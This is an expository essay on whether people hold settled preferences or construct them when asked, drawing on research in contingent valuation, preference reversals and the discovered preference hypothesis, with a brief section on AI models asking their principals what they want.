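# Settled Values or Preferences Formed When Asked: Theory and Evidence on Value Elicitation

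## What it means to elicit a preference

Value elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want by asking them, or by offering them choices and recording what they pick. Economists use it to put a price on clean air, doctors use it when they ask a patient to choose between treatments, and market researchers use it before a product exists. Economists alone had produced at least 7,500 survey studies by 2011, according to *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017). Some of the results have ended up in court. In 1989 a US appeals court ruled that damages for harm to nature could include the value people place on a resource they never use, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill that year made measuring such values a matter of litigation. Consultants for Exxon gathered evidence that surveys could not measure these values reliably, and the government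 responded by convening a panel of experts.

Researchers still disagree about what happens when someone answers a question about what they prefer. On one view, the person already had the preference, and careful questioning brings it out. On the other, people have a few firm values and some familiar preferences, and they form the rest in response to the question.

### Preferences, values and prices

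The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks X above Y. "I like rivers" is not a preference in this sense because it compares nothing. A *specific preference* ranks or values particular options, such as this coffee over that one. A *basic value*, such as health or fairness, is more general and lasts longer, and a person can work out specific preferences from it. Someone can be sure of a basic value without ever having thought about the specific preference a researcher wants to know.

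A person has a *gap* when they have no preference yet between two options. A gap differs from indifference. A customer who is indifferent between two coffees has compared them and finds them equally good, so a few cents off either one would settle the choice, but it would not settle a comparison the customer has never made. Economic theory usually rules out gaps by assuming completeness, which means that for any options X and Y, the person prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them. Everyday choices don't require complete preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a woman who knows she likes one of five objects best can choose it without ranking the other four. The same entry distinguishes gaps by how they could close. Some can close in only one way, because reflection or better information would lead the person to a ranking that was already implicit. Others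 could close in several ways, and nothing about the person yet determines which. A few may never close, because the person cannot compare the options on a common basis. Much of the argument about elicitation is about how many gaps can close in only one way.

Suppose a researcher stops a woman outside the café where she buys the same coffee every morning and asks the most she would pay for it. The researcher then asks the most she would pay, once, towards cleaning a river in another part of the country, which she has never seen. Both questions ask for her *willingness to pay*, the most money a person says they would give for something. Bishop and Boyle (2019), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define the true figure for an environmental improvement by an equation:

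v(P₀, Q₀, y) = v(P₀, Q₁, y − WTP)

Here v is the highest level of satisfaction the woman can reach, given prices P, environmental quality Q and her income y. Q₀ is the dirty river and Q₁ the clean one. WTP is the amount she could pay for the clean river and be exactly as well off as before. Anyone who uses the equation assumes that she can already compare a clean river and less money with a dirty river and more money. If she can't, there is no true WTP for the survey to estimate.

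This is easy to grant for the coffee, because she paid four dollars yesterday, grumbled at five in the airport, and once walked out of a place that charged seven. She has no such experience of paying for the river. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, rank goods by how much experience people have of buying them. Groceries are at one end, followed by appliances, cars and homes. At the other end are air and water quality, wilderness and endangered species, which are not sold in any market. They think people often care a great deal about these last goods but do not hold that value in the form of money.

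The best evidence Gregory and colleagues offer is a 1979 experiment by Slovic, Lichtenstein and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Respondents judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple or fraction of a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups gave nearly the same multiples. A death from alcohol, for example, averaged 0.91 of the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other. If respondents had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger. The groups ranked the causes similarly (their averages correlated at 0.94), but the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about a hundred. Gregory and colleagues allow that other explanations are possible. Perhaps respondents just treated the standard as a mark on a rating scale, but it is hard to see why they would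 do that if they had a sum in mind.

The researcher at the café is collecting *stated preferences*, which are what people say in reply to survey questions. Economists also infer *revealed preferences* from what people do. If the woman buys a flat white when she could have had a filter coffee, they infer that she likes the flat white at least as much. Both kinds of evidence exist for the coffee. An economist could también study what visitors spend on travelling to the river, but this woman never goes, and surveys are the only known way to measure how much people value something they don't use. Researchers therefore rely most on stated preferences when people have the least past behaviour on which to base their answers.

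Revealed preference raises the same puzzle. A purchase on a first visit to an unfamiliar shop may be as improvised as any survey answer. Some economists accept this because they define a preference as only a pattern in choices. For those who think a preference is a state of mind and an answer is a report on it, it matters a good deal whether that state existed before the question.

### Umpires, archaeologists and architects

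The best-known illustration of the disagreement is a baseball joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used in 1990, and that the psychologist Paul Slovic used to open his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*. Three umpires explain how they call balls and strikes. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire with a view of values. On the first view, values exist as body temperature does, and people perceive them with some error. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct their values in the course of answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the research supported the third view.

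In the joke about three umpires, one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two agree that a pitch is a ball or a strike before anyone calls it, and disagree only about how well an umpire can see it. A researcher who takes either view of preferences can hope to measure them better with clearer questions and more attentive respondents. If the third umpire is right, more careful questions will not recover an earlier preference, because there was none. Fischhoff calls these two positions the philosophies of articulated values and basic values, respectively. One reason for taking the third umpire seriously is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another and then put the higher price on the bet they turned down.

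Gregory and colleagues apply the same contrast to the researcher's job. They argue that people who design surveys about the environment should think of themselves as architects, who build something new and must be able to defend it, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

An archaeologist tries to disturb nothing, so a survey modeled on that work should be neutral and offer little help, since anything the researcher adds might contaminate the find. Gregory and colleagues see the researcher as an architect, who has to add things, and they want the survey to work as a kind of tutorial. Researchers would first learn which aspects of a river matter to people (such as its scenery, wildlife and recreational use), then have respondents make trade-offs among them, and build up the sum of money from the parts. Since Gregory and colleagues believe that no hidden figure exists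 for the result to match, they judge the survey by its procedure. It should cover the different dimensions of value, provoke few refusals, and keep out legally irrelevant considerations, such as who caused the damage. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) took up the metaphor and proposed a "building code" that lists the faults that can occur while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for avoiding them.

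If surveys help people construct preferences rather than uncover existing ones, two careful surveys can meet the same standards and still produce different values for the same person. Suppose one survey concludes that a woman values a river at $20 and another concludes $60. A court that must set damages has no further fact about her to help it choose between them. A defender of this view could reply that people who think surveys uncover existing preferences face the same two numbers, and merely have faith that one is nearer the truth.

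One view need not apply to every choice. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes, surgery and environments, and Gregory and colleagues accept a market price as a measure of the value of groceries. The woman may already have a value for coffee, as the archaeologist assumes, but form one for the river only when asked, as the architect assumes.

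*Values and preferences* (2011) separates two meanings of "constructed": a preference may change from one context to another, or a person may calculate it at the moment of choosing. In the debate about elicitation, a *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are in mind at the time. Such a preference can still be consistent, just as someone who multiplies 17 by 24 afresh every morning will get 408 each time.

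### Three tests of stability

Researchers test whether a preference is stable in three main ways: they ask again later, ask in different words or by another method, and observe what the person does. All three tests take place after the first question. Because a preference formed in answering that question could persist, stability is limited evidence that the preference existed beforehand.

If the researcher returns after a month and the woman again offers $20 for the river, there are several possible explanations. She may have had a $20 preference all along. She may have formed it anew each time from the same concern for clean water, the same income, and the same idea of a decent donation. She may simply remember what she said. Or the first interview may have given her a preference that the second one then measured. The survey as a whole could count as reliable even if she and others changed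 their figures, because *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* defines reliability over time by whether people keep their rank order. A sample in which everybody adds a dollar still scores perfectly.

Experiments on choice provide some evidence for this last possibility. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people believed they were choosing subliminally between options flashed on a screen. The options were dummies, so the choice could not express any liking. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to whatever they had supposedly chosen, but only when they believed that they, and not a computer, had made the choice. Older experiments on the same effect are harder to trust. In the usual design, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and rate them again. The item a person picks is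 probably one they liked slightly more from the start, so its second rating can rise even if no preference has changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains why blind choices avoid this artefact, though it also finds other faults in one blind-choice study, on children and monkeys.

The test by wording and method rests on what Slovic calls invariance, the principle that a preference should not depend on how the researcher describes the options or elicits the answer. Economists call agreement between different methods convergent validity, and they have not been strict about it. Gregory and colleagues cite agreement to within about 50 percent either way between surveys and methods based on behaviour. Even close agreement would not show where the preference came from. If two questionnaires both mention that a typical household gives $20, the woman may well answer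 $20 on both.

Failing this test is ambiguous too, because people do not always answer the question that the researcher asked. Fischhoff et al. (1993), in *Embedding Effects*, studied people's tendency to offer about as much for a small part of a good as for the whole. For example, Toronto residents in a study by Kahneman and Knetsch would pay almost as much to maintain fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. In the 1993 study, respondents often misdescribed key details of the scenario they had just heard, and the effect shrank when the researchers judged the answers against the question people thought they had answered. Misunderstanding therefore explained part of the effect, but two ways of asking still usually produced inconsistent preferences. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, argue more generally that people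 who misread or mistrust an offer may be evaluating a different one.

Behaviour looks like the hardest test to pass by accident. Its strictest form, criterion validity, compares answers with something researchers presume to be the true value, usually a real payment or a real vote. In an early example that Johnston and colleagues recount, the prices at which hunters said they would sell their goose-hunting permits were about 60 percent above those at which they did sell for cash. Even if the figures had matched, the question might have helped to bring the behaviour about. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do makes them slightly more likely to do it, with an effect of 0.24 of a standard deviation. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta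 (2016) note that a second review reached a different conclusion, and they consider the case for using the effect in public health limited. An influence this small cannot account for a close match between what a whole population says and does. But people who formed a preference while answering may also keep it and act on it later.

Asking people for their reasons does not help much. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained the choice. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, and participants explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

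Better evidence about what preferences, if any, people had before they were asked requires comparing people with different pasts. Researchers can compare people's *familiarity* with the options and the kind of question, the *frequency* with which they have made such choices and experienced the results, and their *stakes* in the outcome. If people who live beside a river give steadier answers about it than strangers do, their experience has probably given them something that the strangers lack.

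### When an AI system does the asking

Intent alignment is the aim of building AI systems that try to do what their *principal*, the person they act for, wants them to do. In a *delegated task*, the principal leaves some of the decisions to the system. When the system cannot tell what the principal wants, it may have to ask, which presumes that there is an answer.

If a woman sends an AI assistant to order her coffee and it asks which one, she already has a preference to report. If she lets it manage her charitable giving and it asks how much to give to a river charity, she will probably name a sum that the assistant can act on. But she may have formed that preference only because the assistant asked, in which case the wording of the question and whatever the assistant told her beforehand helped determine what she wants. Doctors are already in this position. Slovic reports an argument by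 the philosopher Douglas MacLean that a physician who informs a patient, frames the options and asks for a decision is helping to construct the patient's preference. MacLean thought physicians should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rules for how.

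## Fischhoff's two philosophies of value elicitation

A researcher with a questionnaire can shape people's preferences much as MacLean's physician does. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleague Sarah Lichtenstein discussed this in a 1980 chapter, which Cambridge University Press reprinted in 1988 as *Knowing What You Want*. They write that students of value, choice and attitudes take it as an "article of faith" that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable different events would be. On this view, people may not hold these opinions as numbers, or even in words, but careful questioning can draw them out. An elicitation procedure is therefore a neutral tool that points respondents to the issue the researcher cares about and imposes nothing else on them.

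Some respondents, however, do not know what they want, or find it hard to work out, and the procedure can then strongly influence their answers. The three psychologists describe several ways this can cause error. A confusing question adds random error, while one that hints at a correct response adds systematic error. A question can also suggest that people have clear and coherent opinions on the subject, which leads respondents to give more extreme answers than their views warrant. A larger sample helps with random error, because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low, but it does not correct the error from a hint that every respondent has read.

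Elicitation may harm the respondent as well as the data. If she treats her answer as a guide to action, she may act when caution would have been wiser, or hold back when she should have acted. A number stated with confidence may also hide a vague view that needed careful development. Fischhoff and his co-authors thought there might be no substitute for an interactive procedure in which the researcher openly helps the respondent create her values and put them into words. They did not promise that this would work, since some people's values may conflict deeply, and even the most careful questioning may not resolve the conflict.

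Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic returned to the subject 25 years later in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006). They sort the influences on an answer by four elements of any behaviour: the person whose preferences matter, the thing the person is evaluating, the form of the response, and the surrounding context. They borrow the psychologist William McGuire's remark that the history of psychology is one of turning artefacts into main effects. For example, the effect of question order is a nuisance in a study of what a river is worth, but a finding in a study of how people arrive at values.

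### Articulated values and basic values

Fischhoff named the two sides of the argument in a 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" Schwarz (1994), in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*, describes the philosophy of articulated values as the view that people have well-formed preferences about nearly any topic and can retrieve them from memory when asked. The philosophy of basic values is the view that people have well-defined values for only a few topics, which are very familiar and important to them, and construct a preference when asked about most others.

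In Fischhoff's sense, a person has an articulated value only if she has already worked out how she ranks the options in the question, such as a clean river and $20 less in her pocket, or a dirty river and the $20 kept. She need not have told anyone or put the ranking into words. Saying "I care about clean rivers" is not enough, though in ordinary English it would count as articulating a value. A gap is the absence of an articulated value, and researchers who hold the philosophy of *basic* values expect to find gaps.

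People usually attribute the philosophy of articulated values to economists, although Schwarz thinks many survey researchers share it. Some economists have rejected it as a caricature, and they have a point, since hardly anyone would say outright that people have a price in mind for everything, including every river. Schwarz replies that the assumption is still the standard people have used to judge surveys of willingness to pay. For example, a critic who says a survey failed to measure a value because the answers changed with the wording assumes there was a stable value to measure.

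Many respondents will be between the two extremes. Suppose the woman has never thought about this river, but she gives to a wildlife charity every winter and once voted on a local water bond. She knows roughly what size of gift feels right and that she cares more about otters than boating. She has part of an answer before the interview starts and has to work out the rest.

The two philosophies lead researchers to different conclusions from the same result. For example, respondents might offer $20 for the river after a question about taxes and $45 after one about otters. A researcher who assumes articulated values will conclude that the questionnaire is faulty and revise it until the context stops mattering, which Schwarz notes may never happen. A researcher who assumes basic values will have expected the difference, because context also affects everyday judgments and real purchases. This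 researcher takes the architect's role and might give respondents a suitable frame of reference.

A single demonstration that context changes answers does not settle much, because it is compatible with both philosophies. Comparing where context matters a lot with where it matters little is more informative. The philosophy of basic values implies that these differences should follow a pattern.

### When people are likely to have an answer already

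The two conditions in Schwarz's summary, familiarity and importance, matter for different reasons. Familiarity gives a person practice, as the woman at the café has had with coffee, and importance gives her a motive to think a question through before anyone asks it. Either can be present without the other. An office manager may order paper clips for twenty years without forming any view about them, and a man who cares intensely about how his heart surgery goes may never have thought about the choice between two kinds of valve.

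The surgery example shows why importance is an uncertain guide, since many of the most important choices are also rare. Importance should help only if it has led people to think about the choice beforehand, and many people avoid thinking about surgery until a doctor raises it.

By the same reasoning, public discussion should help, because a woman who has heard her neighbours argue about a dam has met the main considerations before the interviewer arrives. She may also have picked up a slogan that she will repeat consistently without having compared anything. Having fewer consequences to consider should help too. Choosing between two coffees that differ only in taste and price involves one trade-off, whereas a river cleanup that affects fish, flooding, scenery, jobs and taxes involves ten pairs of consequences to weigh against each other, and few people will have done that before being asked.

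It also matters whether the consequences are comparable. A customer choosing between a phone contract with a joining fee and one with a higher monthly charge can add up the payments and compare the totals. She can't calculate how many otters are worth one job in the same way.

Schläpfer and Fischhoff (2010), in *When are preferences consistent?*, propose that to have consistent preferences, people need either a familiar task or cues that substitute for familiarity, such as prices in a competitive market or advice from a trusted and knowledgeable source. But consistency that comes from such a cue is weaker evidence of an articulated value.

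### Assuming the wrong philosophy

Suppose a researcher assumes that the woman has an articulated value for the river when she doesn't have one. Like the archaeologist, he asks a short, neutral question and offers no help. She still has to answer, so she looks for cues, perhaps in the previous question or the interviewer's expression. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that people seek these cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. Advertisers and politicians want to influence the same inferences. Because the researcher gives no help, her answer depends on whatever cues happen to be nearby, yet he records it as her value. If he asks again in other words and gets another figure, he will probably blame the wording and keep revising it.

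The opposite mistake is to assume that a person lacks an articulated value when she already has one. Suppose the researcher, before asking the woman about coffee, takes her through a twenty-minute exercise on acidity, farm wages and the carbon footprint of milk. She may end by choosing a black coffee from a cooperative, with good reasons, and order her usual flat white the next morning. The exercise has wasted her time and given him a worse prediction than simply asking would have. He is unlikely to notice, because her answer developed as she thought, which is what he expects.

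Attitude researchers have a particular reason to fear this second mistake. Schwarz explains that they want to generalise from a sample to a population that has never seen the questionnaire, so they would like respondents to rely only on what would have come to mind anyway. A tutorial makes the sample less like the population. But if most people have no preference about the river, even a brief question does this to a lesser degree, because it leads respondents to form an opinion that people who weren't asked still lack.

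The argument over *contingent valuation* shows how easily the two philosophies get mixed up. Researchers using this method describe a good and a hypothetical market for it, then ask people what they would pay. According to Schwarz, the most fully developed contingent valuation surveys follow the philosophy of basic values, though their designers sometimes deny it. Respondents read a detailed description, often of an environmental change that has not happened and that they cannot have valued before. Researchers frequently remind them of other public goods for comparison.

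Many of the critics' own studies, by contrast, describe the good in fewer than ten words. Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov called this "the headline method". A headline is enough to identify a topic, so it suits respondents who already have a preference to retrieve. It gives too little detail to respondents who have to construct one, and researchers cannot tell exactly what those respondents were valuing. Odd results from headline studies are therefore weaker evidence against the long surveys than they appear. They do suggest that people lack articulated values for many environmental goods, which is a problem for economists who defend the long surveys as measures of values people already had.

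Attitude researchers worry that respondents will use information from the questionnaire, whereas contingent valuation researchers worry that they will use information from outside it. If the woman reads about one river but pictures the one she swam in as a child, her answer of $45 may be sincere but apply to the childhood river instead.

How serious each mistake is depends on what the answer is for. A pollster who wants to know how people will vote can check the poll against the election and need not care about their reasons. Schwarz observes that many critics of contingent valuation would still want to know whether a survey's answers fitted economic theory, even if the survey correctly predicted a real referendum. He finds this surprising, because the theory is known to be wrong about how people behave in real markets. The critics could reply that a court awarding damages needs a defensible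 measure of loss, and that people can vote consistently for a cleanup without having a particular sum in mind.

### One question in four steps

A researcher can choose between the philosophies one part of an evaluation at a time. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides any evaluation into four elements, each of which can go wrong in a different way. Someone has to specify the question. The respondent then has to understand its terms, derive a value for that question from her more general basic values, and express the value in a public form. If she already has an articulated value, she can retrieve it instead of deriving it, but the other three elements are still necessary.

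Suppose the researcher outside the café starts by asking, "What would you pay to clean up the river?" The woman cannot tell which stretch he means, how clean it would become or how soon. She also doesn't know whether everyone would have to pay, whether the money would come out of her taxes, or what would happen if too few people agreed. Two respondents could give different figures because they filled in these details differently. Gregory and colleagues cite Fischhoff and Furby's 1988 complaint that such surveys leave out important information about the good, the payment and the social setting.

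Specifying a question fully takes a lot of work, but researchers can do it. *Eliciting Environmental Values* (Fischhoff, 1997) reports full specifications of a river cleanup and of the BTU tax, an energy tax proposed early in the Clinton administration's first term, from a project funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Citizens were willing to take an active part, and they probed the supplementary analyses sensibly. So ordinary people will sometimes put up with a long question, although the usual excuse for a short one is that they won't.

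Respondents can misinterpret even a complete question. Schwarz and his co-workers asked people to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale whose lowest point was "not at all successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to +5 for others. On the 0-to-10 scale, 34 percent placed themselves below the midpoint, compared with 13 percent on the −5-to-+5 scale. People took the 0 to mean a lack of outstanding achievements and the −5 to mean outright failure. They were following an ordinary rule of conversation by assuming that whatever a speaker includes is there for a reason.

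In this experiment, a man with a completely settled opinion of his own life could choose a low number on one scale and a middling number on the other because the numbers meant different things to him. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people make up their answers, although it is sometimes grouped with evidence that they do.

Checking what people have understood is harder than it sounds, because they leave out what seems obvious. If someone asks "What have you done today?", hardly anyone will mention taking a shower, but most people will tick it if it appears on a list. Similarly, when the researcher asks the woman to describe the cleanup in her own words, she may think it too obvious to mention that all her neighbours would also pay, and he may conclude that she missed it.

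Fischhoff and colleagues note that people also edit the questions they are given, adding features to a bare survey question to make it real enough to answer and neglecting features of a rich real-life choice to make it manageable. A fuller description of the river should therefore reduce how much the woman has to invent, but also increase the number of details she might overlook.

Next she has to derive a value. Suppose she cares about nature, thinks that polluters should pay for their own mess, and wants to save money for her children. None of these gives her an amount of money for the river. Which of them she uses, and how much weight she gives it, will depend partly on what comes to mind. Schwarz distinguishes information that always comes to mind when a person thinks of a subject from information that comes to mind only because the person has just used it, usually to answer an earlier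 question. Context has a larger effect when the second kind makes up a larger share of what comes to mind.

This gives a specific reason why familiarity should make answers steadier. The woman already knows so much about her morning coffee that a preceding question about farm wages adds little, but a preceding question about otters may supply much of what she knows about a river she has never seen. A preceding question may also supply her standard of comparison. The cleanup may look trivial next to a national health programme but urgent next to a new bandstand.

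Even people who are given the relevant considerations can find them hard to apply. In the project on the river and the energy tax, Fischhoff found that people understood in general that their budgets were limited but had difficulty applying this to specific cases. The project also studied respondents' tendency to give similar values to different quantities of a good. Its results were inconsistent with several common explanations, and the tendency was still unexplained at that stage.

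*Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a 2017 survey of about 800 patients in family practices, found a similar difficulty in medicine. The patients rated how important various things would be to them if they were seriously ill. Living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible both had a median rating of 10 out of 10. The two ratings were only weakly correlated, although patients with a trade-off in mind would be expected to rate comfort lower if they rated long life higher. Some of the importance ratings also had very little relation to the treatment patients said they would want.

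The researchers' conclusion that patients could not discriminate between competing values may be too strong. A person can sincerely rate both long life and comfort a 10, because a rating scale never requires giving up one for the other. But a doctor with only those ratings could not tell which treatment to recommend, and would have to ask a further question that the patient might not yet have an answer to.

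Some specialists now begin with people's values. Carenini and Poole's *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* describes a move in decision theory from focusing on alternatives to focusing on values, and discusses the implications for AI research on eliciting preferences. In the river example, the researcher would find out what the woman cares about before showing her any cleanup plan, and could then look for a plan that suited her. She would still have to make the trade-offs, but she would be less likely to forget something that mattered to her because it wasn't on the list.

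Finally, she has to express the value. The researcher wants a dollar figure, but she may have arrived at something like "it matters a fair amount, though less than the hospital". The 1979 experiment on causes of death suggested that people can be fairly clear about relative importance without having a dollar figure to report. The preference reversals that Slovic discusses can also arise at this step, since choosing and pricing are different ways of expressing a value.

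Fischhoff's approach draws on two traditions in psychology. One began with psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the physical stimulus, and led to research on attitudes. The other began with decision theory. Fischhoff describes environmental studies from both traditions that do not assign monetary values, and argues that they can directly inform policies that do not require such values. For example, a river authority choosing between two cleanup plans with the same budget needs to know only which plan people prefer.

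If a policy does require a figure, officials also need to know how seriously to take it. A $20 answer that the woman has thought through and would defend looks the same in a spreadsheet as one she gave to end the interview. One aim of Fischhoff's river project was therefore to find ways to describe how definitive people's answers were, so that policymakers could use them responsibly.

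## Discovered, inherent and constructed preferences

How seriously to take a $20 answer depends partly on how more experience would affect it. Suppose the woman outside the café could vote on river cleanups every month, pay her share each time and go to see the results. Her answers would probably become steadier. They might settle at $20 because a clean river was always worth that much to her. Or $20 might have been the first figure she thought of, and she got used to it. In that case, if she had started at $60, she would have settled somewhere near $60.

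### Discovery through practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In his view, each person already has consistent preferences but does not necessarily reveal them. He thought that biases can influence people's choices when a task is unfamiliar, but that with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

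Plott described three stages that people go through as they gain experience with a task. At first they have a purpose but act impulsively and understand little of their surroundings. Practice, feedback and incentives then make their choices steadier and better considered. Eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally, which matters in a market because the price depends on what everyone else does. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott granted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he thought economists should keep it because no alternative accomplished as much.

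The discovered preference hypothesis appeals to economists because it lets them treat anomalies as errors in what people state, which leaves standard theory intact. Braga and Starmer (2005) discuss this interpretation in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is less reassuring for anyone running a survey about a river. A respondent answers once and never sees the result, so even if Plott is right, there is little reason to expect her answer to match her preference.

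Braga and Starmer also separate learning how a task works from learning what one likes. Someone at her first auction may know exactly what a vase is worth to her but bid badly because she misunderstands the rules. With practice, she will learn the rules and bid better without discovering anything new about her preferences.

Critics often say the hypothesis is hard to test because it does not specify how much practice is enough. If people still contradict themselves after ten rounds, a defender can say that they needed twenty rounds or higher stakes. The economists Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden assessed the evidence in 2001. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden recalls that violations of standard theory often persisted in his group's experiments after participants had done the task repeatedly for pay.

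Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, make versions of the hypothesis testable by tracking the order in which a person chooses. In their simplest model, a person learns how much she likes a dish by eating it once. A traveller who has never eaten Indian food might pick paneer from a menu of dahl, paneer and dosa, then pick dahl at the next meal when paneer is also available. Her choices may look inconsistent only because she was trying the dahl. But if she had already eaten both dishes before they appeared on the same menu, picking paneer at that meal and dahl over paneer at the next would contradict the model, because she already knew how much she liked each. Ferreira and Gravel build both examples from the same four menus and choices, so a researcher who ignored the order could not tell them apart.

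They also consider what the traveller expects of dishes she hasn't tried. If she arrives with a full ranking, and picks familiar paneer over untried dahl and then untried dahl over untried dosa, she should not then pick the dosa over paneer. If she instead expects the same of every untried dish, then leaving paneer for an untried dosa means that the paneer disappointed her, and she should not later prefer it to an untried dahl. A traveller who knows the future menus might try a dish now because she will be able to order it again, or avoid an addictive one for the same reason.

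These are real tests, but they assume that one taste is enough to discover a preference. Someone who thinks it takes five tastes can still dismiss contradictory results found after four.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, asked what would happen if people had fixed tastes but had to learn them. They recruited 646 people online to play a shopping game for money. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, players spent a small budget on bread and imaginary fruits. A unit of bread was always worth 65 points. Each of the ten fruits had a true value between 50 and 80, but players saw only a rough guess at that value until they bought the fruit.

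Players contradicted their earlier choices less often as the game went on, as Plott would expect. But many stopped exploring too soon. Only half of those who played 20 rounds tried everything, and 86 percent bought nothing new in the last three rounds. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread and still missed at least one that really was better. By the end, untried fruits were worth about 15 points more, on average, than players believed. Players who underrate a fruit have no reason to buy it, so they don't discover their mistake as they would if they had overrated it. Players were also less likely to learn about fruits that were rarely on sale.

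The experimenters assigned the tastes, so the game isn't evidence that real people have tastes waiting to be discovered. But it does make stable behaviour harder to interpret, because even if Plott is right, two people with identical tastes could stop exploring at different points and settle permanently on different choices. People almost never get to choose something like a river cleanup, so it is comparable to the rarest fruits in the game.

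Daniel Kahneman raised a different objection in a 1996 comment on Plott's paper. As Sugden recounts it, Kahneman complained that Plott kept the rational model wherever it worked and brought in psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly at other times. A psychologist who took accurate sight for granted would miss this. Similarly, consistent choices need explaining as much as inconsistent ones.

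In emails to Sugden in 2015, Kahneman suggested that people who notice they have given conflicting answers can sometimes tell which one better represents them. His evidence was informal. He had asked people about a theatregoer who loses either her ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, but then said they would buy one after losing the cash. People who considered the lost cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Kahneman thought they regarded the answer about cash as more their own.

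Kahneman had also asked people to choose between health programmes, described once by the lives saved and once by the lives lost. People who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed more genuine to them. If he is right, some conflicts can be resolved in only one way, as with the ticket, while nothing about the person resolves others. Sugden is more sceptical and suspects that people's opinions about which answer is truly theirs also vary with the context.

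### Construction from whatever is at hand

Slovic's view that people construct preferences came largely from his work on preference reversals. In one study, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, using chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when gamblers named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher.

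Plott was one of the first economists to take preference reversals seriously. In 1979, he and David Grether ran experiments openly meant to discredit the finding as far as economics was concerned. They worked from a list of 13 objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted throughout.

A reversal could mean two different things. Call the safer bet H and the long shot L, and let C_H and C_L be the prices a person puts on them. If she is equally happy with a bet and its price, a reversal commits her to the following:

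C_H ~ H ≻ L ~ C_L > C_H

Here ~ means "is as good as" and ≻ means "is preferred to". Read from left to right, the line means that she prefers a sum of money to itself. So either her preferences are circular, or her prices do not match what she would choose.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell whether reversals come from circular preferences or from mispricing. Suppose a woman chooses bet H over the long shot, L, but prices H at $4 and L at $6. The researchers would then offer her a choice between $5 and each bet. If she takes the $5 instead of L, she cannot have thought L was worth $6. Only 10 percent of the reversals were circular, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

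Slovic argues that people reverse their preferences because they give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. Someone who must name a price starts from the prize, which is also in dollars, and does not adjust far enough for the odds. If so, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. When dinners and cinema passes replaced the money, the reversal rate fell from 41 to 24 percent.

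Asking people to choose also introduces a bias. In a problem about road safety, 67 percent of respondents chose a programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 percent of their answers implied the same choice. People who choose need a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend, whereas people who fill in a figure have to decide how much money a life is worth. Slovic and his colleagues found a similar reversal, in which 41 percent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

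The errors follow a pattern. Slovic lists some of the methods people use to decide. They may go by the most important feature, ignore what the options have in common, or think up more advantages for the option they are leaning towards. Since different questions encourage different methods, he sees no reason to treat either the choice or the price as the true preference.

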